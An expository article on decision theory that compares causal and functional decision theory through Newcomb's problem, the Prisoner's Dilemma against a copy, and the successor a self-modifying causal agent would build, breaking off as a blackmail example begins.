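# Son-of-CDT: the successor a causal decision theorist builds, and how it fares in precommitment races

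## Causal decision theory, functional decision theory and the wish to be bound

Son-of-CDT is the decision procedure that an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would give its successor if it could choose any procedure. A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Most economists and game theorists take something like this rule for granted. Yet a CDT agent that expects others to predict its behaviour will often want to commit itself in advance, or to hand control to something that decides by a different rule. Decision theorists have known this for decades, but they disagree about how well Son-of-CDT would do against blackmailers and hard bargainers, and about whether the wish of CDT's followers to replace it counts against it as a theory of rational choice.

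A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome would be if the agent chose the act. Nearly everybody in this debate accepts that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, but they disagree about how to interpret "if the agent chose the act". In the examples below, dollars stand for units of utility, so a second million is worth as much to the agent as the first.

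### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the central puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Some hours earlier, a predictor, which many authors call Omega, scanned the agent's brain and forecast the choice. It put the million in box B if it forecast one-boxing, left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and then went away. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts, and the agent knows all of this.

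The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in box B or it is not, whatever the agent now chooses. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better. If box B is empty, she will signal "take both", so that the agent gets $1,000 instead of nothing. If box B is full, she will also signal "take both", so that the agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The agent therefore knows her advice without seeing the signal, and the same reasoning applies if there is no such friend. People who one-box nearly always leave with a million dollars and people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand, but on this view that is weak evidence for one-boxing, just as the wealth of business-class passengers is weak evidence that buying an expensive ticket makes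 people rich.

Philosophers have argued about the puzzle for more than fifty years and have reached no consensus. (Evidential decision theory, CDT's main traditional rival, has the agent choose the act that it would be the best news to learn it had taken, and so has it one-box.)

Putting the two-boxing argument into a formula takes one further idea, the causal counterfactual: what would happen if one changed the act and recomputed only its physical effects. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a long entry on an online reference site, explains it with a pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a different claim and quite possibly false. To assess it one keeps the world just as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes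 the decision and nothing else, and runs events forward from there. Writing □→ for "would, in that sense, lead to", the expected utility of an act under CDT is

EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

Here a is an act, Σ sums over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of o. P(a □→ o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. The agent calculates EU for each available act and does the one with the highest EU.

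At the boxes, let p be the probability the agent gives to box B being full.

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Both lines use the same p, because taking box A cannot change what is in box B. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, however likely the agent thinks it is that box B is full. An agent that can do this calculation will also see that it is going to two-box, and that a good predictor foresaw this. It will then set p at about 0.01 and expect about $11,000. It still takes both boxes, because with p at 0.01, one-boxing is worth only $10,000.

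### Choosing before the scan

Now suppose the same agent chooses a few hours earlier, before the predictor has scanned it. Its values and decision rule are unchanged, but it has some way to ensure that it will one-box when the time comes. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent pays an assistant $100, or even $100,000, to stand beside the boxes and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. This is called precommitment, or binding, which means acting now to fix what one will do later, even if one would then prefer otherwise.

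The difference is that hiring the assistant can causally affect the forecast. The agent hires the assistant before the scan, which then picks up from the agent's head that the assistant will be there. So when the agent works out the causal counterfactual for "I bind myself", it recomputes the forecast along with everything else downstream.

Let q be the predictor's accuracy, which we assume for simplicity is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent that binds itself to one-box finds the million with probability q. An agent that stays free will two-box, as the sum above shows, so it finds the million only if the predictor is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − q.

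Binding: q × $1,000,000

Staying free: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The value of binding is the first line minus the second, (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive when q exceeds 0.5005.

| Predictor's accuracy (q) | Binding to one-box | Staying free and two-boxing | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.60 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
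| 0.90 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 1.00 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Against the 99% predictor, a CDT agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind itself in advance to one-boxing. Even a predictor very slightly better than a coin flip gives the agent a reason to bind itself, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

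An agent that tries to save the assistant's fee by merely resolving to one-box will break its resolution when the boxes arrive, because it will repeat the earlier calculation and find that doing so gains it $1,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. Binding therefore helps only if the agent's later reasoning cannot undo it.

After the scan, nothing the agent does can affect the forecast, so p is again the same in both lines and a binding promise to one-box has a value of minus $1,000. A CDT agent that hired the assistant in the morning would pay to send him away in the evening, which critics call inconsistency over time.

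A CDT agent wants to bind itself only when the binding would help cause something it cares about, not whenever its behaviour is correlated with a good outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this by comparing Newcomb's problem with another old example, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself does no harm. It is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smokers mostly die of cancer and abstainers mostly do not, just as two-boxers mostly end up poor and one-boxers rich. Suppose a CDT agent could bind itself to take one box before the forecast is made, or to abstain from smoking before the cancer spreads. The agent, they write, "would leap at the first opportunity, and scorn the second", a point they credit to Simon Burgess. Promising to one-box changes the forecast, whereas promising to abstain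 costs the agent $1,000 and has no effect on the lesion.

The same problem can arise without brain scanners. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert and a selfish driver offers a lift into town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, a CDT agent would not pay, because paying would only lose it money. It knows this in advance, so it cannot honestly promise to pay and most likely stays in the desert. If it values its life at $1,000,000, and the driver misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often, then a binding promise is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, while an empty one is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. The gain from binding is $979,010, almost the same as in the case of the boxes.

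### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a rule whose followers would have no use for the assistant. The rule is functional decision theory (FDT), one of a family called logical decision theories. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it.

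Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two pocket calculators, one in Paris and one on the far side of the globe, with the same sum, 6288 + 1048, entered into each. If the first shows 7336, one can be fairly sure that the second does too. No signal passes between them, and they may differ completely in design, but they agree because both carry out the same calculation. Two events are logically dependent in this way when both follow from the same computation and neither causes the other. (Yudkowsky and Soares use a wider term, "subjunctive dependence", which also covers ordinary causation.) Logical dependence is stricter than correlation. Suppose both calculators happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one instead, the other would still be pink.

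A competent predictor is related to the agent much as one calculator is to the other. It runs a model of how the agent decides, and the model's answer matches what the agent later does unless the predictor makes a mistake. So when an FDT agent asks "what if I two-boxed?", it supposes that the model's answer changes along with its own.

Arbital writes the rule as a formula, which in slightly plainer notation is

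Q(s) = [ argmax over π of Σ P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) × U(o) ] (s)

Q is the agent's decision procedure, the whole calculation it is now running, and s is what the agent observes. A policy, π, is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. ⌜Q = π⌝ is the statement that Q, as a matter of logic, outputs π. The triangle ▷ has the same role as the arrow □→ in CDT, so P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) is the probability that outcome o would hold if that statement were true. Σ, o and U mean what they meant before. "Argmax" picks the policy with the largest sum, and the (s) at the end picks the act which that policy assigns to s. FDT chooses a whole policy and CDT a single act, but this makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees nothing there that bears on its choice. Apart from this, the formulas differ only in what the agent changes when it imagines acting otherwise.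 Under CDT it changes a physical act, while under FDT it changes the result of a calculation and every event that depends on that result.

When the FDT agent faces the boxes, it compares two imagined worlds. In one, its procedure outputs one-boxing, so the predictor probably forecast this and the box is full with probability 0.99. In the other, its procedure outputs two-boxing and the box is full with probability 0.01.

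One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The FDT agent takes one box. Its figures are the same as those in the 99% row of the table, and the two match for every value of q because the second line equals (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The FDT agent does the same calculation that the CDT agent did before the scan, but does it hours after the predictor has filled the boxes.

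An FDT agent that knows how it decides will be 99% sure that box B is full, but it still takes only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that it should take both by saying that the agent does not ask what it would get if its hand moved differently while its procedure stayed the same. For it to two-box, its procedure would have to output two-boxing, and then box B would probably be empty. The agent need not believe that its choice changes the past. It can share all of a CDT agent's beliefs about physics and predictors and still differ on which imagined worlds are relevant to a choice.

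In the smoking lesion problem, FDT agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so imagining a different output from the agent's decision procedure does not change the chance of cancer. More generally, the two theories give the same advice whenever the agent's act causes everything that would change with it, as is the case in much of ordinary life. They differ when something else in the world runs or models the agent's procedure.

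### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The plainest case of something else running the agent's procedure is an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, have two identical deterministic agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating. Each knows that the other is identical. Each may cooperate or defect, and the payoffs to either one are these:

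| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the copy cooperating and holds it fixed, since nothing the agent does now can affect the copy's choice. The expected value of cooperating is 2p, and that of defecting is 3p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

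An FDT agent reasons that its copy will choose whatever it chooses, because both run the same procedure. It therefore ignores the upper right and lower left corners of the table, where the two act differently, and compares only mutual cooperation, which yields 2, with mutual defection, which yields 1. So it cooperates, and so does the copy, even though each agent cares only about its own payoff.

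David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* describes the game as "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner." The copy's cooperation corresponds to the million, and the extra 1 for defecting corresponds to the thousand in box A. Nate Soares's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014) retells the game as a trade of tokens between two clones, with payoffs in dollars, and attributes the problem to the difference between causal and logical connection. Once the clones exist, neither one's decision affects the other's, but both are bound to decide alike. Causal counterfactuals include only a decision's effects, so they leave out this logical connection.

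Many causal decision theorists think defection is correct here. Soares and Fallenstein agree that if somebody could rewrite one agent alone after the copying, rewriting it to defect would be the best move. But they deny that an agent deciding by the procedure it shares with its copy is in that position.

A CDT agent would again want to bind itself before being copied. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy and then enters the copying machine, the rewriting causes the copy to cooperate too, and the original gets 2 instead of 1. Immediately after the copying, an agent that had not rewritten itself would see no gain in doing so, because the change would not affect the copy.

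The match need not be exact, but it must be much closer than the forecast needs to be in Newcomb's problem. Against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, the break-even point is a match of 75%, compared with 50.05% in Newcomb's problem. It is higher because the extra payoff from defecting is half the payoff from mutual cooperation, whereas the thousand in Newcomb's problem is a thousandth of the million.

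### What would follow from a different output

FDT depends on the symbol ▷, which there is no agreed method for computing. Mathematically, a decision procedure run on a given input has only one output. If Q outputs one-boxing, then supposing that it outputs two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 3159. It is hard to say what else would then be true, or which laws of arithmetic would still hold. For causal counterfactuals, the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to recompute the effects of a change from a diagram of what causes what, and how to draw that diagram from observation and experiment. Nothing comparable exists for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares make their examples work by giving the agent a finished diagram of what depends on its procedure's output. They describe finding such a diagram from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT,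 but they regard the difficulty as technical because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false.

Soares and Fallenstein, working on an earlier theory in the same family, describe two attempts and find both inadequate. One extends Pearl's diagrams to include logical connections. The agent would have to recognize its own procedure wherever it occurs, even in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. It would also have to handle things that only partly resemble it, such as an opponent that mirrors its move 80% of the time.

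The other attempt drops the diagram and has the agent search for proofs in formal arithmetic of statements of the form "if the procedure outputs this policy, the outcome is that one". The agent starts from the best outcome, works down, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. This can go wrong because in logic anything follows from a falsehood. Take a program that always outputs Low, where the outcomes of High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Since one can prove that the program does not output Med, one can also prove "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3", and the search may then return Med as the best policy. This error does not arise when the searching procedure examines itself, so the method still works in some of the most important cases. Even so, Soares and Fallenstein doubt that tracing logical implications is the right way to specify what would happen, and the method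 has no obvious extension to settings that involve chance.

Arbital's reply to this objection is that many discussions of CDT take causal counterfactuals as given, and that FDT is no less precise than CDT when CDT is treated that way. The reply has some merit, since Soares and Fallenstein themselves complain that nobody has said how to single out "the agent's act" in a world made of transistors or neurons, which CDT also requires. It seems good enough for exact copies and for predictors of stated accuracy, because the description of the case already settles what depends on what. It is much less reassuring when two agents are only somewhat alike, or when each is trying to work out what the other will conclude. In those cases a follower of FDT is given no diagram of what depends on what, and two followers might draw different ones.

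In cases where the diagram is clear, a CDT agent will pay, before the scan or the copying, to bind itself to do what an FDT agent would do without being bound. But a promise covers only one pair of boxes, so the agent needs a new promise for every predictor it expects to meet. An agent that can rewrite itself, as a computer program might, could instead replace its whole way of deciding at once. Does a CDT agent that can bind itself this thoroughly become an FDT agent?

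## The successor a causal agent would build

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself builds a successor that is close to an FDT agent but not the same. The successor treats a predictor just as an FDT agent would if building the successor affects that predictor's forecast, and just as an ordinary CDT agent would otherwise. The CDT agent arrives at this design using the same rule it already uses to choose between boxes.

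### Choosing a policy at the time of binding

Building a successor is an act like any other, so the agent values it by what it would bring about. Suppose that at some moment t, the time of binding, the agent can give its successor any policy at all, and that nobody can undo the choice later. Suppose too that other parties care only about what the successor does or would do, and not about how it reaches its decisions. (Some awkward cases further on drop this second assumption.) Let Bₜ(π) stand for the act of installing policy π at time t. Its value is the usual CDT sum:

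Vₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(Bₜ(π) □→ o) × U(o)

Pₜ stands for the agent's probabilities at the time of binding, and the other symbols mean what they meant before. The agent installs the policy with the highest value, and the successor follows it from then on:

Son-of-CDT(s) = [ argmax over π of Vₜ(π) ] (s)

This closely resembles the formula for FDT. In both, the agent picks a whole policy and then looks up the act that policy assigns to its observation s. But an FDT agent supposes that its procedure has a certain output as a matter of logic, and lets everything that depends on this output change. Here the agent supposes a physical event at a particular moment, so only the effects of that event change. Soares and Fallenstein say that from t onwards, the successor does whatever would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t.

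It may seem that a successor tied to the probabilities of time t must ignore whatever it learns afterwards. It does not, because a policy has an entry for every observation: take an umbrella if it is raining, leave it at home if it is dry. Where nobody forecasts the successor's behaviour, the sum breaks up into one piece for each observation s:

Vₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(s) × (expected utility of doing π(s) after observing s)

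The agent can then choose the best entry for each observation s separately, and that entry is the action a CDT agent would take on observing s. So Son-of-CDT behaves like any CDT agent when it deals with the weather or with people who don't try to predict it.

The sum does not break up in this way if somebody's forecast responds to the policy, because the entry for one observation may then affect how likely that observation is. Arbital mentions a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which box B is transparent too. Omega has put the million there if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing box B full. Suppose that Omega makes its forecast by examining the successor, and is right 99% of the time. A successor that leaves box A when box B is full, and takes the thousand when box B is empty, can expect

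0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

A successor that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000, as with the opaque box. The CDT agent therefore installs the first policy. Its successor will most likely see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and will leave the thousand, whereas a CDT agent would take both. Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it follows the policy that looked best before its observations instead of choosing again after them. Son-of-CDT is updateless about whatever it observes after t, but Pₜ already includes what its builder learned before t.

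As Soares and Fallenstein point out, an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that chooses afresh after each observation, by adopting the other's choices as its policy. The reverse is not true. So a CDT agent loses nothing by choosing a policy for its successor, provided it chooses well.

The successor, unlike its builder, has no wish to replace itself. Rewriting oneself is an act, so a policy already has entries for when to do it and what to turn into. If some later rewriting would raise Vₜ, then a policy that included it would have scored higher at time t, and the agent would have installed that policy instead. The successor judges every proposed change by the same Vₜ, and nothing scores higher than what it has. An ordinary CDT agent at a later time u judges by Vᵤ, which uses new probabilities and counts only the effects of acts at u. By that standard the old plan may well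 look bad. (The argument takes for granted that the builder did its sums correctly. A successor that found a mistake in them would have every reason to put it right.)

### The rewriting at seven o'clock

An example on Arbital shows where the successor differs from FDT. An agent starts out following CDT, gains the power to rewrite its own code at 7am, and faces Omega's two boxes at 9am. Box B is opaque again. Omega scans the agent at 8am in one version and at 6am in the other.

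If the scan is at 8am, the agent rewrites itself before the scan, so the rewrite affects the forecast. The calculation is the same as for hiring the assistant. A successor that takes one box is worth $990,000 and one that takes both is worth $11,000, so the agent builds a successor that takes one box.

If Omega scans the agent at 6am, it has the information it needs before the agent can rewrite anything. At 7am the agent assigns some probability p to box B being full, and it uses the same p for every successor it considers building. Whatever p is, the expected payoff from taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than from taking only box B, just as it is when the agent faces the boxes itself. The agent therefore builds a successor that takes both boxes in this case.

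Omega foresaw the rewriting in both cases. When it scanned a CDT agent at 6am, it could predict that the agent would rewrite itself at 7am and that the successor would take both boxes. It therefore left box B empty, with its usual 1% chance of error, so the successor can expect $11,000. The two cases differ only in what the 7am agent believes it can affect. The three kinds of agent compare as follows, using the same numbers.

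| Expected takings at 9am | Omega scans at 8am | Omega scanned at 6am |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent that never rewrites itself | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Son-of-CDT, bound at 7am | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT agent | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The policy that maximizes Vₜ already has the right entry for every problem the agent might meet, so the agent needs no special clause for Newcomb's problem and does not need to know at 7am that anyone will ever offer it boxes.

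The same distinction applies to clones. Suppose the agent will play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself made after 7am. The copy has whatever policy the agent installed, so installing cooperation makes both cooperate and yields 2, whereas installing defection yields 1. Son-of-CDT therefore cooperates with this clone.

If the clone was instead made at 6am, it also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, and it reasons exactly as the original does. Each assigns some probability p to the other building a cooperator, and treats p as unaffected by its own choice. Building a defector then looks better by 1 whatever p is, so both build defectors and each gets 1. The two successors are identical and know it, just as they would be if the clone had been made at 7:30am.

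### A target that moves

Soares and Fallenstein combine both halves of the clone example in one sequence. At t = 1, an agent can rewrite itself. At t = 2, somebody copies it. At t = 3, the original and the copy can each rewrite themselves, and at t = 4 they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. CDT prescribes at t = 1 that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate. If the agent doesn't, CDT prescribes at t = 3 that it leave itself unchanged and defect.

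The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, since it always wants the highest payoff it can get for itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the instruction to maximize expected utility does not by itself determine which act is best, because one also needs a method for working out what would happen if one acted differently. They call the preferences and the method together the "optimization target". A CDT agent's target changes over time. At t = 1 it is the best outcome according to the causal counterfactuals of t = 1, and at t = 3 it is the best outcome according to those of t = 3. The agent at t = 1 can see that its target will change, and it will pay to prevent this by building Son-of-CDT, an agent whose target stays fixed.

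At t = 3, the copies have no objection to mutual cooperation, but each refuses to cooperate alone. Suppose a technician comes to each copy separately and offers to install a patch that would make it cooperate. Each refuses, and would even give up as much as 1 unit of payoff to avoid the patch, because it holds the other's move fixed. It therefore regards the patch as a way of cooperating alone, although both copies are bound to give the technician the same answer. Now suppose the technician has a single button that patches both copies, and asks one of them whether to press it. That copy says yes, since pressing the button would raise its payoff from 1 to 2.

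### Where the boundary runs

Arbital summarizes Son-of-CDT as an agent that follows logical decision theory about correlations that arose after 7am and CDT about correlations that arose before. The time is a good rule of thumb, but what matters is whether the act of binding is among the causes of the prediction. In the more careful version in Arbital's shorter entry, *Son of CDT*, the successor acts as if it controlled the things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation, meaning that a chain of causes leads from its creation to them.

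A forecast can come after the agent rewrites itself without being causally influenced by the rewrite. Suppose Omega scans the agent at 6am and saves the scan to a file, and the agent rewrites itself at 7am. At 8am Omega uses the file to work out that the agent will have rewritten itself and what the rewritten agent will do, then fills the boxes accordingly. Nothing that happened in the agent at 7am influenced the file or what Omega read in it, so the agent at 7am holds the forecast fixed and has its successor take both boxes. If Omega had thrown the file away and looked at the successor itself, the successor would have taken one box. The successor's choice would differ between the two cases even if Omega reached the same conclusions by nearly the same reasoning.

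In the other case, two copies of a program are separated by distance. They are loaded from the same disk at 6am, one on Earth and the other on a probe near Neptune, about four light-hours away. Both can rewrite themselves at 7am, and at 9am they play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, each entering its move locally. The probe moves two hours after the rewriting on Earth, but a signal sent from Earth at 7am would not arrive until about 11am. Each program therefore concludes that it cannot affect the other's move, and builds a successor that defects.

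In Pearl's causal diagrams, Son-of-CDT treats everything downstream of the act of binding as varying with its policy, and keeps its builder's probabilities for everything else. FDT instead considers what follows from the output of the decision procedure, which also determines the result of the calculation that Omega runs from the old file.

An agent will often be unsure which side of the boundary a prediction lies on. Let r be the probability it gives, at 7am, to Omega using a scan of the successor, and 1 − r the probability of Omega using the scan from 6am. If the successor will not find out which, the two policies compare like this:

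One-boxing: r × $990,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000p

Two-boxing: r × $11,000 + (1 − r) × ($1,000,000p + $1,000)

One-boxing is better by $980,000r − $1,000, which is positive whenever r is more than 1 in 980. At these stakes, even a very small chance that the prediction causally depends on the binding is enough to make the successor behave as an FDT agent would.

If r is one half, the agent at 7am values finding out the time of the scan at $500, because half the time its successor could then take an extra $1,000. But suppose Omega foresees at 6am whether the successor will find out. Successors that don't find out take one box and average $990,000 whichever scan Omega used, while successors that do find out average only $11,000 in the 6am cases. Finding out therefore lowers the overall average by $489,500. The agent would still pay for the information, because it believes the contents of the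 box don't depend on whether its successor finds out.

The boundary can also shift if the agent is unsure whether it is real or simulated. Suppose Omega makes its forecast by simulating the whole morning in such detail that the simulated agent cannot tell that it is not the real one. An agent deciding what to build at "7am" might then be the simulated one. If it is, building a one-boxer causes Omega to put the million in the real box, even though the scan dates from 6am. Let z be the probability that it is the simulated agent, and suppose the simulation is perfect and the agent cares how much money the real agent gets. Building a one-boxer gains $1,000,000 with probability z and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − z, so it is worthwhile if z is more than 1 in 1,001. An agent that reasons this way can reach FDT's answer by purely causal means. But the argument does not apply if the predictor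 works from a general theory of how such agents behave, or if the agent, when simulated, would not care what happened to the original.

### Why later descendants keep the same boundary

Son-of-CDT may go on to build agents of its own. According to Arbital, all of these share one "magic moment", the moment when the original CDT agent wrote Son-of-CDT's code, and it does not reset when a new agent is created.

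Suppose the successor built at 7am builds a new agent at noon, which faces the boxes at 1pm, and Omega bases its forecast on a scan of the successor at 8am. The successor follows the policy that looked best at 7am, which specifies what to build at noon. At 7am, the scan was still to come and would reveal what the successor was going to build. A line of agents ending in a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and a line ending in a two-boxer is worth $11,000, so the policy has the successor build a one-boxer. An ordinary CDT agent building at noon would instead build a two-boxer, because it would consider only what its act at noon could cause, and the 8am scan would already be past.

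The boundary does not move backwards either. If Omega's forecast rests on a scan from 6am, then as of 7am nothing anyone builds at noon can affect whether the box is full, so the new agent will take both boxes. Its descendants will do the same, however capable they become and however much they learn about predictors.

The time at which an agent binds itself therefore has a permanent effect. If two CDT agents have the same values and beliefs, but one binds itself at 7am and the other at noon, an 8am scan will be worth $979,000 more to the first. Nothing the second agent or its descendants do afterwards will make up the difference. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors has good reason to rewrite itself without delay.

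### The case for building an FDT agent instead

A CDT agent would build Son-of-CDT rather than an FDT agent, which some people find hard to believe. They argue that the agent wants as much money as possible, so if it can build either one, it will build the one that ends up richer. FDT agents collect $990,000 no matter when Omega does its scan, whereas Son-of-CDT collects that sum only if the scan is late enough.

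*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) supports part of this. It presents an earlier theory in the same family as FDT and argues that a CDT agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate a follower of that theory on a large class of problems. Yudkowsky imagines a world so full of chocolate-chip cookies that people have evolved the ability to make irrevocable resolutions to keep to their diets. A resolution to take only box B, made before the predictor's examination, would serve the same purpose as the hired assistant. But the example depends on the resolution coming before the examination, and the objection requires the agent to do the same afterwards.

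If Omega scans a CDT agent at 6am, then at 7am the agent knows itself well enough to expect an empty box, so it puts p, the probability that the box is full, at 0.01. It therefore values an FDT successor, which will take one box, at $10,000, and Son-of-CDT, which will take both, at $11,000. The FDT successor would be worth more only if the agent used a higher p for it, on the ground that Omega would have foreseen it. The agent uses the same p for both because it holds fixed whatever its act does not cause. An agent willing to let p vary with its choice at 7am would also have let it vary when choosing boxes, and so would not have been a CDT agent.

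The objection sometimes assumes that Omega looks at the new agent, sees that it will take only one box, and puts the million in. In that case the forecast depends causally on which agent was built, so Son-of-CDT takes one box too. However the scans are arranged, an FDT successor cannot come out ahead by the CDT agent's own reckoning, because the CDT agent picks the policy with the highest Vₜ out of all policies, including the one an FDT agent would follow.

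The objection is right that, among many agents Omega had scanned at 6am, those that built FDT successors at 7am would earn far more than those that built anything else. A CDT agent can accept this and predict it in advance. It will reply that the higher earners already had full boxes waiting for them, and that it would like to have been one of them, but that copying what they built would not fill its own box. Two-boxers have always said the same about one-boxers. The choice of a successor raises the same disagreement two hours earlier.

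### One procedure or many

A different objection is that there is no single procedure a CDT agent would build. The agent builds whatever would have the best effects in its world, which depends on who else is there and what they reward. On this view, Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, and "FDT after 7am and CDT before" is just one possibility.

Two characters from Arbital illustrate the point, though they appear there for another purpose. Upsilon puts a million dollars in box B only for agents that take one box because "one-boxing" comes before "two-boxing" in the alphabet, so agents that take one box for any other reason find it empty. Omicron hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer, whatever they choose. If a CDT agent learns at 7am that Upsilon will inspect its successor's code at 8am, it has a strong reason to build a successor that decides alphabetically, at least when choosing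 boxes. If Omicron is nearby, the agent has reason to stop being a CDT agent even if nobody will ever offer it a box. In neither case would a plain FDT successor be the natural choice, even for predictions made after 7am.

These cases break the derivation's initial assumption that other parties care only about what the successor does. Arbital calls problems like Upsilon's and Omicron's unfair for this reason. It calls Omega's fair, because Omega fills the box for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their motive. The short description of Son-of-CDT is accurate for fair problems. For unfair ones, we have to let the agent choose among whole programs and replace Vₜ(π) with the value of installing a given program, counting everyone's reactions to its code among the effects. The best program will then vary a great deal from world to world.

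Those who think Son-of-CDT is a definite thing can accept all of that. The rule for selecting the program is the same in every world, and it is as definite as CDT, which is no less definite for recommending an umbrella in one town and a sunhat in another. This seems right, but only the rule is definite, and the program it selects still depends on the world. Someone who claims that Son-of-CDT will behave in a particular way therefore has to say what sort of world it was built for.

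In every world, the builder will not give up anything it values for the sake of a reaction that its building cannot cause. Suppose that Upsilon inspected the agent's code at 6am, predicted what the agent would build, and filled or emptied the box on that basis. The agent of 7am then has no reason to build an alphabetical chooser, however richly Upsilon has rewarded such agents in the past. The environment can therefore shape the successor freely, but only through reactions that the building causes. This limit matters for the claim that the successor inherits its builder's weakness in bargaining, because that claim concerns opponents who settled their demands without waiting to see what the agent would build.

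Some of the indefiniteness comes from CDT itself. The formula requires a single event to count as the act of binding, but a real program might take five minutes to overwrite its own code. If Omega scans the program two minutes in, whether the forecast is causally downstream of the binding depends on which physical event counts as the binding. CDT doesn't specify how to choose that event, a complaint Soares and Fallenstein made about acts in general.

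More generally, for any decision theory X, Son-of-X is the agent that a follower of X would turn itself into if it could. Theorists find such agents unsatisfying for two reasons. First, they are opaque. Instead of asking what X recommends, one has to work out what a follower of X would become and then what that new agent would do, and one usually understands the new agent much less well than X. Second, they lack a justification of their own. The arguments for X support deciding as X recommends, and if there were equally good arguments for deciding as Son-of-X does, people would have given it a name that did not refer to X.

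The time of binding determines which scans the policy can influence. Real agents have limited computing power and keep working things out as they run, so it also determines how much thinking goes into the policy, which the 7am example hides. An agent that binds itself after a moment's thought may be relying on very poor estimates, and could permanently commit its descendants to a bad policy. If it thinks for longer, it may work out facts, such as what a rival has decided to demand, that it would have been better off not knowing when it settled its policy. Vₜ doesn't help choose t, because each possible t has its own V.

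One reply to the worry about opacity is that if a CDT agent makes good decisions, its decision to hand over to Son-of-CDT is presumably good too, and needs no more examination than any other decision it makes. If CDT agents make bad decisions, they are a problem with or without a successor. This reply works well when the agent rewrites itself before anyone has studied it, because the rewrite can then causally influence every prediction that matters. It is weaker if someone already has a copy of the agent's original code, since that person can base a prediction or a threat on the original version, which no later rewrite can affect.

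## Blackmail based on the agent's original code

Two blackmail cases from Soares and Fallenstein show how such a copy can leave the agent open to blackmail. In both, the agent is a program that has grown rich on the stock market, and the blackmailer is an AI researcher with a reputation for honesty and for predicting what programs will do. A CDT agent would have paid to bind itself in advance if the researcher has the code it is running now. But if the researcher has the code the agent started out with, a CDT agent refuses to bind itself, even though doing so would protect it, and may even pay to avoid being bound.

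### Counterfactual Blackmail

The researcher obtains the agent's current code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million within that day. Because a crash would also hurt the researcher, the researcher releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

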